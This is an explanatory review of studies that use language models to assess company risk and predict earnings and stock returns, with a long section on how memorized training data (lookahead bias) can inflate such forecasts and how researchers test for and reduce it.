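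Earlier researchers measured political risk by counting phrases such as "economic policy" that appeared within ten words of "risk" or a similar word. This method misses risks that speakers don't explicitly call risks. In 2018, for example, analysts asked the Korean phone company SK Telecom about a proposal to separate the sale of handsets from phone contracts. Nobody on the call described this as a political or regulatory risk, so the word count detected none, while GPT-3.5's assessment placed the company's risk near the top of the distribution.

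Kim and colleagues tested the measures against each company's actions and two kinds of stock volatility. Implied volatility is the volatility investors expect, as inferred from option prices. Abnormal volatility compares a stock's movements in the weeks after the call with those of the previous year. The table shows the change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in assessed risk.

| Risk | Outcome | Change |
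|---|---|---|
| Political | Implied volatility | +0.04 standard deviations |
| Political | Abnormal volatility | +0.06 standard deviations |
| Political | Capital investment | −1.3% |
| Climate | Capital investment | −0.8% |
| Political | Chance of lobbying the next quarter | +1.40 points (average 13.5%) |
| Climate | Chance of filing a green patent the next quarter | +0.73 points (average 12.1%) |
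| AI | Chance of filing an AI patent the next quarter | +2.39 points (average 10.4%) |

These effects are statistically significant but small. Implied volatility averaged 48.8%, with a standard deviation of 26.8 points, and a company with political risk one standard deviation above average would have an implied volatility of about 49.9%. The links with lobbying and patents are better evidence that the measures capture the intended risks. Each action was generally most strongly associated with the corresponding type of risk, although AI risk was also associated with lobbying and green patents.

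When the researchers put GPT-3.5's measures and the word counts into the same regression, GPT-3.5's measures were still linked to volatility, and the word counts were generally redundant. For lobbying, both remained informative. The assessments also did better than the summaries, and the researchers attribute this to the model's general knowledge.

That knowledge could include what happened after the calls, so Kim and colleagues repeated the tests on calls from January 2022 on, after the model's training cutoff. The political and climate assessments still predicted both kinds of volatility, but the summaries no longer significantly predicted abnormal volatility. AI risk, which had shown little connection with volatility before 2022, predicted it in the later calls. The basic result therefore does not depend on outcomes in the model's training data. The advantage over word counts is less certain,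 because the word-count data ended in early 2022 and most of the comparison covers years included in GPT-3.5's training data.

The two methods also disagree about which companies are at risk. The correlation between GPT-3.5's political assessment and the word count was only 0.12, so they can hardly be measuring the same thing. Oh points out that a language model reads more flexibly than a word count and also uses outside information, and the study can't separate the effects of these two differences. Oh suggests repeating the study with models trained only on text from before each date, and testing whether the measures predict specific corporate incidents that are otherwise hard to foresee.

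Oh is also concerned that the researchers allowed for related errors within a company but not between companies in the same quarter. Stocks tend to become volatile together, as in early 2020, so the data contain fewer independent observations than calls.

The evidence on returns is weaker. Kim and colleagues sorted stocks by each risk and compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth, after allowing for the five Fama-French factors. The alphas were 5.28% a year for political risk (t = 1.51), 6.72% for climate risk (t = 1.90) and 6.36% for AI risk (t = 2.31). Only the AI risk alpha passes the usual significance threshold of t = 1.96. The data cover about five years.

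In these portfolios, riskier companies had higher returns, whereas Alder got a low score for its worrying paragraph. Both can be right, because bad news lowers a stock's price when investors learn of it. If they then demand extra return for holding a risky stock, its average return over the following years will be higher. A study that links risk language to returns therefore has to specify the period over which it measures returns.

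These figures come from the paper's first version (October 2023). The March 2025 revision had no withdrawal notice. *Utilising Generative AI Tools to Monitor Systemic Risks in Global Banking* (2025) describes how a regulator, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, also uses its own language model to look for emerging risks in banks' earnings calls.

### Thirteen models on quarterly reports

*From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, from October 2026, tests return prediction directly. Its researchers gave 13 language models the MD&A sections of 45,964 quarterly reports from 2001 to 2024, with a median length of 6,494 words. The models were open ones from 2024 and 2025 with 7 to 32 billion weights, such as Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B, and are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The researchers prompted each model to start from a score of zero, adjust it once if the evidence justified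 it, and return a score from −1 to 1.

The researchers ranked companies that filed on the same day and compared the ranking with abnormal returns, meaning each stock's return minus the market's. They did this for the filing day and for the next trading day. If a report came out after the market closed, the next trading day counted as the filing day.

Some prompts also included accounting ranks, which ranked the company against others filing on the same date by revenue, profit, debt, cash and similar items, and by the change in each since the previous year. Others included analysts' forecasts and recommendations. The averages below are simple means over the 13 models.

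| Information in the prompt | Event day, average RankIC | Next day, average RankIC | Event day, Qwen3-32B | Next day, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.050 | 0.019 | 0.071 | 0.026 |
| Accounting ranks | 0.055 | 0.028 | 0.060 | 0.030 |
| Text and analysts' expectations | 0.049 | 0.020 | 0.061 | 0.032 |
| Text and accounting ranks | 0.057 | 0.027 | 0.076 | 0.039 |
| All three | 0.057 | 0.027 | 0.074 | 0.034 |

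In a paired comparison that averaged over the models on each date, adding accounting ranks to the text raised RankIC by 0.0089 on the event day and 0.0098 on the next day, and both gains were statistically significant. Adding analysts' expectations brought no gain on average, perhaps because prices already reflected them.

The same table also shows that the text adds little to the accounting ranks. Adding thousands of words of management's discussion raised the average from 0.055 to 0.057 on the event day and lowered it slightly on the next day. Text helped nine of the 13 models on the event day but only six on the next day. It helped the larger Qwen models more than Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-NeMo-12B, so stronger models might gain more.

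Investors could have profited only from the next-day predictions. The event-day return is measured from the previous day's close, so if a company files at 3 p.m., most of that day's return comes before anyone can read the report. Many companies also announce their earnings on the same day or shortly before, and the price may be reacting to that announcement. RankIC for the next-day return was about half as high as for the event-day return.

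To check that the models were combining the two kinds of information, the researchers gave Qwen3-32B each company's text with another company's ranks, for example Alder's discussion with Birch's accounts. They removed names and dates from the text in all three versions.

| Input to Qwen3-32B | Event-day RankIC | Next-day RankIC |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.062 | 0.021 |
| Text and the company's own ranks | 0.072 | 0.028 |
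| Text and another company's ranks | 0.049 | 0.011 |

The wrong ranks made the forecasts worse than having no ranks. The improvement from the correct ranks must therefore come from their content, because if a longer prompt or the presence of numbers were the cause, the wrong ranks would have helped too.

Qwen3-32B also did much better than simpler ways of using the text. A standard count of positive minus negative words had an event-day RankIC of 0.019, and the change in that count from the previous quarter scored 0.026. To predict returns from 2013 to 2024, the researchers trained a ridge regression (a linear regression that keeps its weights small to avoid fitting noise) on the returns of earlier years. It scored 0.071 with accounting data and analysts' expectations, and 0.074 when they added the text. Qwen3-32B scored 0.101 without training on returns.

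This result is weaker than it looks. The researchers did not test decision trees, which clearly beat a regression in Chen and colleagues' study. The ridge regression was also fitted only to past data, whereas Qwen3 came out in 2025 and its training data may have covered the whole test period. The researchers did not test the models on filings from after their training cutoffs.

Five of the 13 models had extra training on financial material. As a group, they did better than the general-purpose models on the event day, but not reliably on the next day. The general-purpose group includes some of the weakest models, so comparing a specialized model with the one it was built from is more informative. Fino1-14B was less accurate than its parent, Qwen2.5-14B, on the event day whatever information it received. Fin-R1-7B usually beat its parent.

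The models' forecasts of next quarter's EPS were close to the analyst consensus only on average. The average forecast was higher than 43% of analysts' forecasts for the same company, but only 41% of the models' forecasts fell between the lowest and highest analyst forecasts. The models were often too low for one company and too high for another. When the model instead started from the analysts' average and proposed an adjustment, 59.5% of its forecasts fell within the analysts' range, but they were less accurate.

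The reported increase in average error, 10.798, has no stated unit and is unlikely to be in dollars. The prompt limited adjustments to $3 a share, so an increase of $10.80 would mean the analysts' average missed by at least $7.80 a share. Other figures also suggest starting from the consensus did not help. The share of forecasts that beat the median analyst barely changed, and the share that beat the best analyst fell by 7.4 points.

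### What earnings calls add to company characteristics

A trained model can show more precisely what text adds to numbers. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (Matera, 2025) used managers' prepared remarks from 35,203 calls on annual results. Matera hid every figure and date in the remarks so that the embeddings would capture how managers described the business rather than the results themselves. FinBERT, a small language model for finance that predates the test period, then turned each set of remarks into an embedding of 768 numbers.

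Matera then used gradient boosting to predict the change in earnings one, two and three years ahead, measured as a share of the stock price. One version of the model used 446 company characteristics, including accounting items, past returns and the latest earnings surprise. The other also used the embeddings. Matera trained both on the earliest 70% of the data and tested them on the rest. R² is the share of the variation in earnings changes that a model explains. The last two columns compare the model's squared error with that of the median analyst forecast after the call.

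| Years ahead | R², characteristics, % | R², with text, % | Error below analysts', characteristics, % | Error below analysts', with text, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.59 | 55.81 | 5.75 | 8.38 |
| 2 | 38.02 | 38.80 | 26.42 | 27.50 |
| 3 | 33.26 | 35.35 | 29.59 | 31.64 |

Both versions beat the analysts, but most of the improvement came from the characteristics. Text reduced the squared error by between 1% and 3%. For one year ahead, the calculation is

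1 − (1 − 0.5581) / (1 − 0.5459) = 0.027.

Matera reports larger reductions of 7% to 9%, which come from a statistical test that adds back an allowance for the noise in estimating a bigger model. The test is good for checking whether the text contains any information, which it clearly does. But anyone using the forecasts would get the smaller improvement.

Part of the lead over analysts comes from the analysts' optimism. In the full sample, they overestimated the rise in earnings by an average of 0.80% of the stock price one year ahead, 1.54% two years ahead and 1.80% three years ahead. Subtracting these averages from every forecast would remove roughly 6%, 13% and 16% of the analysts' squared error. At one year, that correction does about as well as the 446 characteristics. These estimates are rough because the averages cover all years, while the errors cover only the test period.

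The R² values themselves look too high. The typical company's earnings supposedly rose by 3.8% of its stock price in a single year, yet at 20 times earnings, a company's whole annual profit is only 5% of its price. Earnings also supposedly rose by at least 1.2% of the stock price at more than three quarters of companies, whereas Kim and colleagues found that earnings rose at all in only 55.5% of cases. Comparing a year's earnings with a single quarter's would produce figures like these and make the "change" easy to predict. The comparison with analysts should be less affected, since subtracting actual earnings from the forecast cancels out the starting level.

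Matera also used Llama 3 70B to rewrite the calls to stress one theme at a time while keeping the facts the same. When the rewritten remarks emphasized uncertainty more, the trained model's prediction of actual earnings fell by 0.41% of the stock price, but its prediction of analysts' forecasts fell by only 0.09%. Matera concludes that analysts pay too little attention to warnings. However, no analyst read the rewritten calls, so the result describes patterns the model learned from real calls.

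### Item 1A and the risks that companies share

Most work on Item 1A has classified the risks rather than tried to predict returns. *Taxonomy-Aligned Risk Extraction from 10-K Filings with Autonomous Improvement Using LLMs* (2026) extracted 10,688 risks from the 2024 reports of S&P 500 companies and matched them to a fixed list of categories. Interest rate risk applied to 83% of banks, compared with 22% of all companies. The system received no industry labels, yet risk profiles were 63% more similar between companies in the same industry than between companies in different industries.

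This suggests that the labels reflect real differences, but investors already know which companies are banks. To be useful, shared risks in the text would have to explain why stocks move together when industry does not explain it. *Financial Risk Relation Identification through Dual-view Adaptation* (2025) compares shared risks with industry for 337 companies, using the standard human-made division into 74 industries as its benchmark.

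Researchers can also turn a risk score into a candidate return factor by buying the companies with high scores and selling short those with low ones. *DisclosureBeta* (2026) proposes such factors for political and climate risk, and explains why a poor measure can hide a real effect. If investors earn an extra 4% a year for bearing political risk but the score has a reliability of only 0.5, the measured premium will be about

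0.5 × 4% = 2%,

which could easily be lost in the noise. A weak result such as Kim and colleagues' for political risk therefore does not prove that the risk has no effect on returns. It is also no reason to assume that a better measure would find one.

Even a perfect reading of a disclosure reveals only what the company chose to write. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) applied language models to 9,821 UK annual reports and found mentions of actual harm from AI in only seven, almost certainly because companies report incidents elsewhere. News is an alternative source that appears much more often than annual reports and also covers private companies. *Modeling and Detecting Company Risks from News* (2025) classified company risks in 277,112 Bloomberg articles.

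Few studies appear to compare language models directly with human analysts on risk. More often, people check the models' labels. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), for example, a human coder checked Claude Opus 5.5's labels on 100 passages from company filings. This kind of check can show whether a model and a person classify a passage the same way, but not which of them would better predict a stock's volatility. To test that, analysts and a model would have to rate the same companies' risks before the outcomes were known, which none of the studies of returns and volatility described above did.

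### What a small RankIC means for one stock

The average next-day RankIC with text and accounting ranks was 0.027, and the best model's was 0.057. If scores and returns both follow bell curves, the probability that the higher-scored of two stocks does better is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, with r = 2 sin(π × RankIC/6).

This gives 50.9% for the average model and 51.9% for the best one.

Such a small advantage can be statistically significant because the researchers averaged it over many days. Qwen3-32B's average event-day RankIC of 0.076 has a t-statistic of 9.3, which together with the study's other figures implies about 1,330 days of data. The daily values had a standard deviation of about 0.30, four times the average. If they roughly follow a bell curve, the ranking was worse than random on about 40% of days. On a typical day, a model also gave only about five different scores, so many companies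 were tied.

Other evidence suggests that knowing the news gives only a small advantage. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) found that language models given simple conversational prompts classified stocks only slightly more accurately than chance. Zhang and Zhang describe an experiment in which people saw the next day's front page of the *Wall Street Journal* and bet on the S&P 500. They were right 51.5% of the time. About 45% of them lost money, and 16% lost everything.

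Suppose that a model with the average next-day RankIC scores Alder one standard deviation below the other companies because of its steel contract, and that next-day abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 3%. The expected effect on Alder's stock is

−0.028 × 3% = −0.08%,

which trading costs could easily exceed. Despite the warning, Alder would still have about a 49% chance of doing better than the average company that filed that day.

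## Tests of whether models remember the outcome

Qwen3-32B's training data may have covered the returns it was predicting, which casts doubt on its rankings. The same doubt applies to most tests of language models on past financial statements, earnings calls and news. Several researchers have tried to find out how much of the models' apparent skill comes from memory.

### How hindsight gets into a forecast

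On July 28, 2020, a headline reported that Kodak's shares had tripled on news of a government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs. The rally continued the next day, and the shares closed up another 318%. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, use this case to explain how a model can seem to predict a return:

1. The training data include both the headline and the next day's articles about the rally. Training adjusts the model's weights so that "Kodak", "loan" and "July 2020" make words like "soared" more likely.
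2. Years later, a researcher gives the model the headline and asks whether the news is good or bad for the share price.
3. The model computes a probability for each possible answer, and what it learned from the later articles raises the probability of "good".
4. The researcher compares the answer with the return on July 29 and records a correct forecast.

Most people would have answered "good" from the headline alone, so we can't tell from the correct answer whether the model interpreted the news or remembered the rally. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) argue that the same is true of any forecast about a period the model has memorized. According to *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026), Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found that GPT-4o could give the S&P 500's closing level with an error of less than 1% for dates in its training period, but did much worse for later dates.

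Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date does not change its weights. To follow this instruction, the model would have to identify when each thing it learned became public, then predict as if it had never learned the later parts. Training does not attach dates to what a model learns. Roy and colleagues also mention a Federal Reserve study in which models recalled the release dates of economic data only roughly, sometimes missing by several days.

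Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether a model would mention later events that it could not have predicted from the text it was given. They gave Llama 2 70B earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked for each company's risks in 2020. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist when the calls took place, appeared in 6.8% of the answers, including one about a September call by the video company Zoom. Telling the model not to use future information did not eliminate the problem.

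Most hindsight is harder to spot. In the same answer about Zoom, the model mentioned competition as more companies shifted to remote work. An analyst could have written that in 2019, but it became far more important in 2020. Sarkar and Vafa found that "pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared 3.6 times as often when the model predicted risks for 2020 as when it predicted risks for 2019. So deleting answers that mention COVID-19 would not remove the bias.

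In another test, a model had to pick the winners of US House elections from the candidates' biographies. It was right 70% to 80% of the time in races decided by 0.5 to 2 percentage points, which researchers commonly treat as unpredictable. These tests can prove that a model used information from after the event, but a model that passes them may still have used some.

### What GPT-4 could recognize in anonymized accounts

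Glasserman and Lin (2023) proposed removing company names from news headlines before asking a model to predict returns. Sarkar and Vafa point out that this works only if the model can't infer the company from the rest of the text. In their test on earnings calls, a model correctly guessed 70% of the names they had removed. When they removed the dates, the correlation between the year the model guessed and the actual year was 0.79.

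Accounts offer fewer clues than an earnings call, in which managers discuss their products and competitors. Kim and colleagues ran a similar test on 10,000 sets of anonymized accounts. They asked GPT-4 for the ten most likely company names and the most likely year, and required an answer even if it had no idea. It named the right company in 0.07% of cases, or seven in 10,000. If a correct name anywhere in the list counted, ten names picked at random from the sample's 15,401 companies would do about as well:

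10 / 15,401 = 0.065%.

GPT-4 named almost the same ten companies every time, including Tesla, Facebook and Amazon, so it was probably right only when the accounts happened to belong to one of them.

This is good evidence against one explanation of GPT-4's 60% accuracy. Suppose that it had no skill, always predicted an increase when it did not recognize the company, and was always right when it did. To raise accuracy from the base rate of 55.5% to 60.3%, it would have to recognize a share r of the companies such that

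r = (0.603 − 0.555) / (1 − 0.555) = 0.108,

or about 11%. A model that could identify one company in nine would have named far more than seven in 10,000.

The guesses about the year were no better. GPT-4 named the correct year in 2.95% of cases, compared with 1.85% for picking one of the 54 years at random. But it answered 2021 in 63% of cases and 2020 in 33%, and the sample has more companies in recent years. Allowing for both, Kim and colleagues calculated that the same mix of answers assigned at random would be right 3.3% of the time.

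These guesses came from a simple prompt. The chain-of-thought prompt, which produced the 60% accuracy, might bring out more of what the model remembers, so Kim and colleagues repeated the test with it on 500 sets of accounts. GPT-4 was again rarely right. A sample that small can't rule out rare recognition. If GPT-4 recognized one company in 200, it would still have an 8% chance of naming none of the 500.

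A more basic limitation is that a model could remember an outcome without being able to name the company. Alder's next annual report will print this year's net income of $4 million beside next year's figure, because an income statement covers several years. A model trained on that table could learn that next year's numbers tend to follow this year's, without connecting either to the name Alder Kettles. Kim and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify the company from its numbers, but a forecast only requires linking this year's numbers to next year's. Asking only for the most likely names also misses weaker associations that might be enough to change a close forecast from "decrease" to "increase".

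A model may therefore still remember the outcome when the prompt contains only numbers. Levy (2026), in *Caution Ahead*, examines numerical reasoning and lookahead bias, and attributes much of AI models' apparent superiority on accounting and finance tasks to modeling artifacts rather than an economic mechanism. If that applies to GPT-4's forecasts, its fluent discussion of margins and turnover doesn't prove that it used those ratios to reach its answer.

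Multiplying every amount in a company's accounts by the same number could help separate memory from analysis. With a multiplier of 1.37, Alder's revenue would rise from $50 million to $68.5 million, but its operating margin would stay at 12% and its asset turnover at 1.25. A model that relied on ratios should give almost the same forecast, while one that recognized the original figures would lose that advantage. Company size is informative, so some change in the forecasts would be reasonable, but a multiplier close to 1 would keep this effect small.

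### Accuracy in crisis years and after the cutoff

Kim and colleagues also argue that a model with hindsight should have done well in crises, because it would know that most companies' profits collapsed. Instead, GPT-4's accuracy dropped sharply in 2008, 2009 and 2020. The argument depends on whether the year in their table is that of the accounts or that of the earnings GPT-4 was forecasting. The published scores offer a clue. By the earlier formula for F1, the shares of predicted and actual increases add up to

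p + a = (1 − A) / (1 − F1),

and half of this sum is the average of the two shares.

| Year in the table | GPT-4, accuracy, % | Network, accuracy, % | Average share of increases, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 60.73 | 60.27 | 41 |
| 2008 | 51.06 | 50.62 | 43 |
| 2009 | 48.86 | 48.57 | 53 |
| 2019 | 59.01 | 58.35 | 41 |
| 2020 | 50.25 | 49.72 | 56 |

These years probably refer to the accounts, with the earnings coming a year later. Otherwise, earnings increases would have been rare in 2019 and common in 2020, when the pandemic struck. If the years do refer to the accounts, GPT-4's accuracy was 60.73% for earnings in 2008 and 59.01% for earnings in 2020, both above its average for the last ten years of the sample. The low score labeled 2020 would be for earnings in 2021, during the recovery.

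The conclusion still holds, though it needs a different argument. A model using hindsight should also have predicted the recoveries well, but GPT-4 did badly on those. The small neural network had no information about any of these events, yet its accuracy rose and fell with GPT-4's. Both findings make it unlikely that GPT-4 often inferred the year and used information about the economy from its training data. They do not rule out memory of individual companies, which could add a little accuracy in every year.

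The best check is a forecast of fiscal 2023 earnings from fiscal 2022 accounts, in which GPT-4's accuracy was 58.96% and the neural network's was 59.10%. Companies published their full-year 2023 results in early 2024, after the model's training data ended. The length of that gap is less clear, because OpenAI's latest GPT-4 Turbo had a cutoff of December 2023, when most companies had reported three quarters of the year. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the test on an older version with a cutoff of April 2023, and report similar results.

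The result shows that GPT-4 can match the network without remembering the outcome. It is weaker evidence on whether memory raised the scores for earlier years. Over the last ten years of the main sample, GPT-4's yearly accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points, so a two-point drop from lack of memory would not stand out in a single year. Sarkar and Vafa point out that similar accuracy before and after a cutoff does not rule out lookahead bias, because one period may be easier to predict than the other.

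Comparing GPT-4 with the network helps account for how easy each year is to predict, because an easy year is easy for both. But the paper's overall and yearly figures contradict each other and lead to different conclusions. GPT-4 trailed the network by 0.14 points both overall and in 2023, which suggests that memory contributed nothing. In the yearly figures, however, GPT-4 led by 0.51 to 0.94 points in each of the last ten years of the sample and first fell behind in 2023. That was the only year it could not have remembered, which suggests that memory may have helped it in earlier years.

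The lead also varies suspiciously little from year to year. Fiscal 2021 has about 5,300 cases. If GPT-4 and the network disagreed on even 20% of them, chance alone would move the lead by about 0.6 points from one year to the next, but its standard deviation over the last ten years was just over 0.1 points. Until someone recomputes the table, the safest conclusion is that memory explains at most a small part of GPT-4's accuracy on anonymized accounts.

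### A regression that detects memory

Gao and colleagues' method, which they first published in December 2025, can test for memory within the training period. It does not require retraining the model or knowing what its training data contained. They start by splitting an outcome, such as the next day's return, into the part that a perfect forecaster could have predicted and the part that nobody could:

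outcome = true expectation + surprise.

An honest forecast would equal the true expectation. A contaminated forecast also contains some of the surprise:

forecast = true expectation + γ × L × surprise.

L is how much the model remembers about this company on this date, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). γ, also from 0 to 1, is how much such memories generally influence its forecasts. The distinction matters because a model may recall an outcome without using it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, could recall many quarterly results that it failed to forecast from the accounts.

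To estimate L, the researchers ask the model a separate question about whether a company's share price went up or down on a given day. The question contains only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date. The model has to answer "up", "down" or "unknown", and because the question contains no news, a model with no memory of that day should answer "unknown". L is the total probability the model gives to "up" and "down". If those probabilities are 0.7 and 0.2, L is 0.9.

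The last step is a regression:

outcome = β₁ × forecast + β₂ × L + β₃ × (L × forecast) + error.

β₃ measures whether the forecast is more closely tied to the outcome where the model remembers more. If memory plays no part, β₃ should be zero. A positive β₃ is evidence of lookahead bias.

Suppose there are four equally common situations and γ = 0.5. The table shows what the model would forecast for stocks it does not remember and for stocks it remembers fully.

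| True expectation, % | Surprise, % | Actual return, % | Forecast if L = 0, % | Forecast if L = 1, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −1 | −2 |

All the averages are zero, so the slope of returns on forecasts is the sum of forecast × return divided by the sum of squared forecasts:

L = 0: (3 − 1 − 1 + 3) / (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 1

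L = 1: (6 + 0 + 0 + 6) / (4 + 0 + 0 + 4) = 1.5.

The regression therefore gives β₁ = 1 and β₃ = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the test detects the contamination. The average squared error also falls from 4 to 1, which would look like skill to anyone who did not know about L.

The example also shows how the test can fail. If γ were 1, the forecasts for remembered stocks would equal the actual returns. Their slope would be 1, the same as for stocks the model knows nothing about, so β₃ would be zero despite perfect memory. Gao and colleagues rule out this case by assumption. It is less of a problem when the model can answer only "good", "neutral" or "bad", as in their test on headlines, because those answers can't match the size of the returns.

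### Memory in headlines and investment plans

Gao and colleagues applied the test to Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, whose training data ends in December 2023. The model rated 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023 as bad (−1), neutral (0) or good (1) for the company's stock, a design they took from Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023). The next day's return was 0.21% higher for each step up in the rating, after allowing for average differences between companies and between dates.

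When they added L, the slope was 0.141 for headlines about days the model did not remember, and β₃ was 0.162 (t = 3.64). For a day that it was certain it remembered, a step in the rating was therefore worth

0.141% + 0.162% = 0.303%,

more than twice as much. L averaged 0.414, so memory contributed about 0.162 × 0.414 = 0.067 percentage points to the average slope, or roughly a third of it.

L measures the model's tendency to answer, whether or not the answer is right. The researchers therefore checked whether its answers about past prices contained information. The gap between the model's probabilities of "up" and "down" predicted the actual return only in the half of cases with higher L.

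The estimate of one third depends on surprises being equally large at every value of L. L was highest in 2020, averaging about 0.88, and stock prices moved unusually far that year. A correct rating is worth more when prices move more, so part of β₃ may reflect volatile markets instead of memory. Dividing each return by the stock's recent volatility before running the regression would show how much.

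For headlines from 2024, after the cutoff, L was practically zero (at most 0.0001). Gao and colleagues stress that β₃ was no longer statistically significant, but the effect of L is hard to estimate when L hardly varies. It is more informative that the ratings still worked in 2024, when a step was worth 0.436%, twice as much as in the training period. The model therefore did not need memory to interpret headlines. *Discussion* (2026), a set of conference slides about the study, recommends measuring predictability and lookahead bias separately.

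The second application followed an earlier study in having a model predict changes in capital spending from earnings calls, on a five-point scale from −1 to 1. Llama-3.3-70B read the first 1,000 words of each of 106,994 calls from 2006 to 2020. An increase of 1 in the predicted score was associated with an increase in capital spending two quarters later of 0.547% of total assets. β₃ was 0.512, barely significant at t = 2.01.

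Gao and colleagues describe the effect of memory as 12% of the model's predictive power, meaning that a one-standard-deviation increase in L raises the slope by 12%. But L averaged only 0.028, because the model rarely remembered anything about a company's capital spending. Memory therefore contributed 0.512 × 0.028 = 0.014 to the average slope, less than 3% of the total. By the same measure, memory mattered about twelve times as much for headlines, presumably because newspapers report share prices far more often than quarterly investment.

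In the check after the cutoff, the model's answers to the question that contained only a name and a quarter still predicted capital spending in 2024 (t = 2.98), even though it could not have remembered the outcome. The name itself probably carries information, since a chip maker, for example, is likely to invest more than a software company. The regressions for 2006 to 2020 removed lasting differences between companies, but the one for 2024 covered too short a period to do so and removed only differences between broad industries. The question is therefore a pure test of memory only if researchers also control for what the name reveals.

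Nobody appears to have used this method on the anonymized accounts. A researcher could give GPT-4 Turbo only a company's name, ask whether its EPS rose in each year, and then check whether the anonymous forecasts were more accurate where L was high. This would detect the kind of memory that a name-guessing test misses. OpenAI's API provides the probabilities needed for the calculation.

### Information that masking removes

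*Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that masking names and numbers can make a model's forecasts worse even if the original forecasts did not rely on memory, because masking also removes useful information. For example, an announcement of 10,000 layoffs suggests deepening trouble at a retailer close to bankruptcy, but may suggest good control of costs at a profitable technology company. Masking reduces both announcements to an unnamed company laying off an unstated number of employees.

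To measure the loss, the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to use a company's earnings call to estimate how likely Standard & Poor's was to downgrade its credit rating in the next 12 months. They used 2,488 calls from November 2023 to December 2024, all after the model's October 2023 cutoff. The model scored the original text of each call and two masked versions. In one, a program replaced names, numbers, dates and places with placeholders. In the other, a language model masked the text, paraphrased it where necessary and checked whether it could still identify the company or the date, for up to three rounds.

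| Text | Company names the model could still identify, % | Higher chance of a downgrade per standard deviation of the score, points |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 6.1 |
| Placeholders | 66.9 | 4.7 |
| Masked and paraphrased by a language model | 9.0 | 4.9 |

Masking weakened the forecasts by about a fifth. Memory could not explain the drop, because the downgrades happened after the training data ended. When the same regression included both the original and masked scores, the masked score added nothing. Placeholders were a particularly poor choice because they removed as much information as the more thorough method but still left two thirds of the companies identifiable.

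Wu and colleagues asked the model to score ten credit risks separately and quote a passage for each. They attribute about 40% of the predictive power lost when names and numbers were removed to the model citing different evidence or none, and about 60% to it drawing different conclusions from the same passage. Restoring either the numbers or the names of people and organizations raised the figure from 4.7 points back to 5.8.

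The loss from masking after the cutoff can serve as a benchmark for earlier periods. If masking lowers performance by 1.4 points when memory is impossible but by 3 points on older data, memory may account for the other 1.6. For calls from the year before the cutoff, Wu and colleagues' estimates imply that placeholders lower performance by 1.8 points. This is not significantly different from 1.4, so they found little sign of memory in this task.

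That comparison is limited because many of the 12-month windows that began before the cutoff ended after it, so their full outcomes could not have been in the training data. Wu and colleagues repeated the test with three-month windows and again found no sign of memory. For stock returns, the scores were significantly less predictive before the cutoff. Memory can't explain that, so they call the comparison uninformative for returns.

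Kim and colleagues kept the numbers in the financial statements but removed each company's identity and industry, so GPT-4 was not told whether a margin belonged to a grocer or a manufacturer. Its accuracy might have been higher with company names, even without any memory of the outcomes. Comparing its accuracy on named and anonymized statements from after the model's training cutoff would measure this effect.

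### Remedies and their costs

Each of the main ways to deal with lookahead bias gives up something.

| Remedy | Protection | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test only on outcomes after the cutoff | Complete, if the cutoff is accurate | Short samples, and a model that ages while results come in |
| Mask names, dates and numbers | Partial | Loses real information |
| Train models only on text up to each date | Complete, if the choice of texts uses no later information | Expensive training, so the models are small |
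| Filter out forecasts that seem memorized | Unproven | Extra computation and fewer forecasts to combine |

Testing a model on outcomes after its training cutoff is the simplest remedy, and in some trading tests, such as *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026), it has made a large difference to returns. Li, Tu and Zhou did this for their EPS forecasts by centering their two-year window on GPT-4 Turbo's cutoff. However, annual earnings provide only one new set of outcomes a year, so covering both a recession and a recovery would take many years. By then the model would be obsolete, and its provider might have withdrawn it. Gao and colleagues chose an open model partly because anyone can keep a copy.

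Date-limited models allow long tests without hindsight, because a researcher can forecast 2008 with a model trained only on text up to 2007. He et al. (2025) trained two families of these models, ChronoBERT with 149 million weights and ChronoGPT with 1.5 billion. Both are much smaller than Llama-3.3-70B. Training a model as capable as GPT-4 costs millions of dollars, and a long test would need a new one for every year.

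Even old text can carry hindsight if someone selected it later. Sarkar and Vafa give the example of a collection of news about companies that are still in business today. A model trained on it would learn that companies in trouble usually recover, because the articles about those that failed are missing.

Date-limited models have also produced the most direct estimate of how much the bias matters. According to Roy and colleagues, He and colleagues used news to predict next-day returns and earned about the same Sharpe ratio with their models as with a much larger conventional one. The conventional model was also more capable, so it should have done clearly better if memory gave a big advantage. He and colleagues conclude that lookahead bias is modest in this task. Gao and colleagues found that memory explained about a third of the slope for headlines, but the two results are compatible because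 the studies used different models and measures.

The last remedy is to keep the ordinary models and discard forecasts that look memorized. Roy and colleagues built such a filter, MemGuard-Alpha, for seven models with up to 7 billion weights. It used membership inference methods, which judge whether a text was in a model's training data from the probabilities the model assigns to the text's words. In March 2026 they reported that the filter greatly improved a portfolio of 50 large US stocks.

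They have since withdrawn that claim. An audit found that they had charged trading costs to the competing strategies but not to their own, and had treated trading days about three weeks apart as consecutive, which inflated every Sharpe ratio. The filter had also removed nothing on 57% of the stock-date pairs. In the corrected results, which cover 277 trading days, the Sharpe ratio was 0.19 with the original filter and 0.22 with no filter. A repaired filter reached 0.37, but simply dropping the weakest of the seven models gave 0.38.

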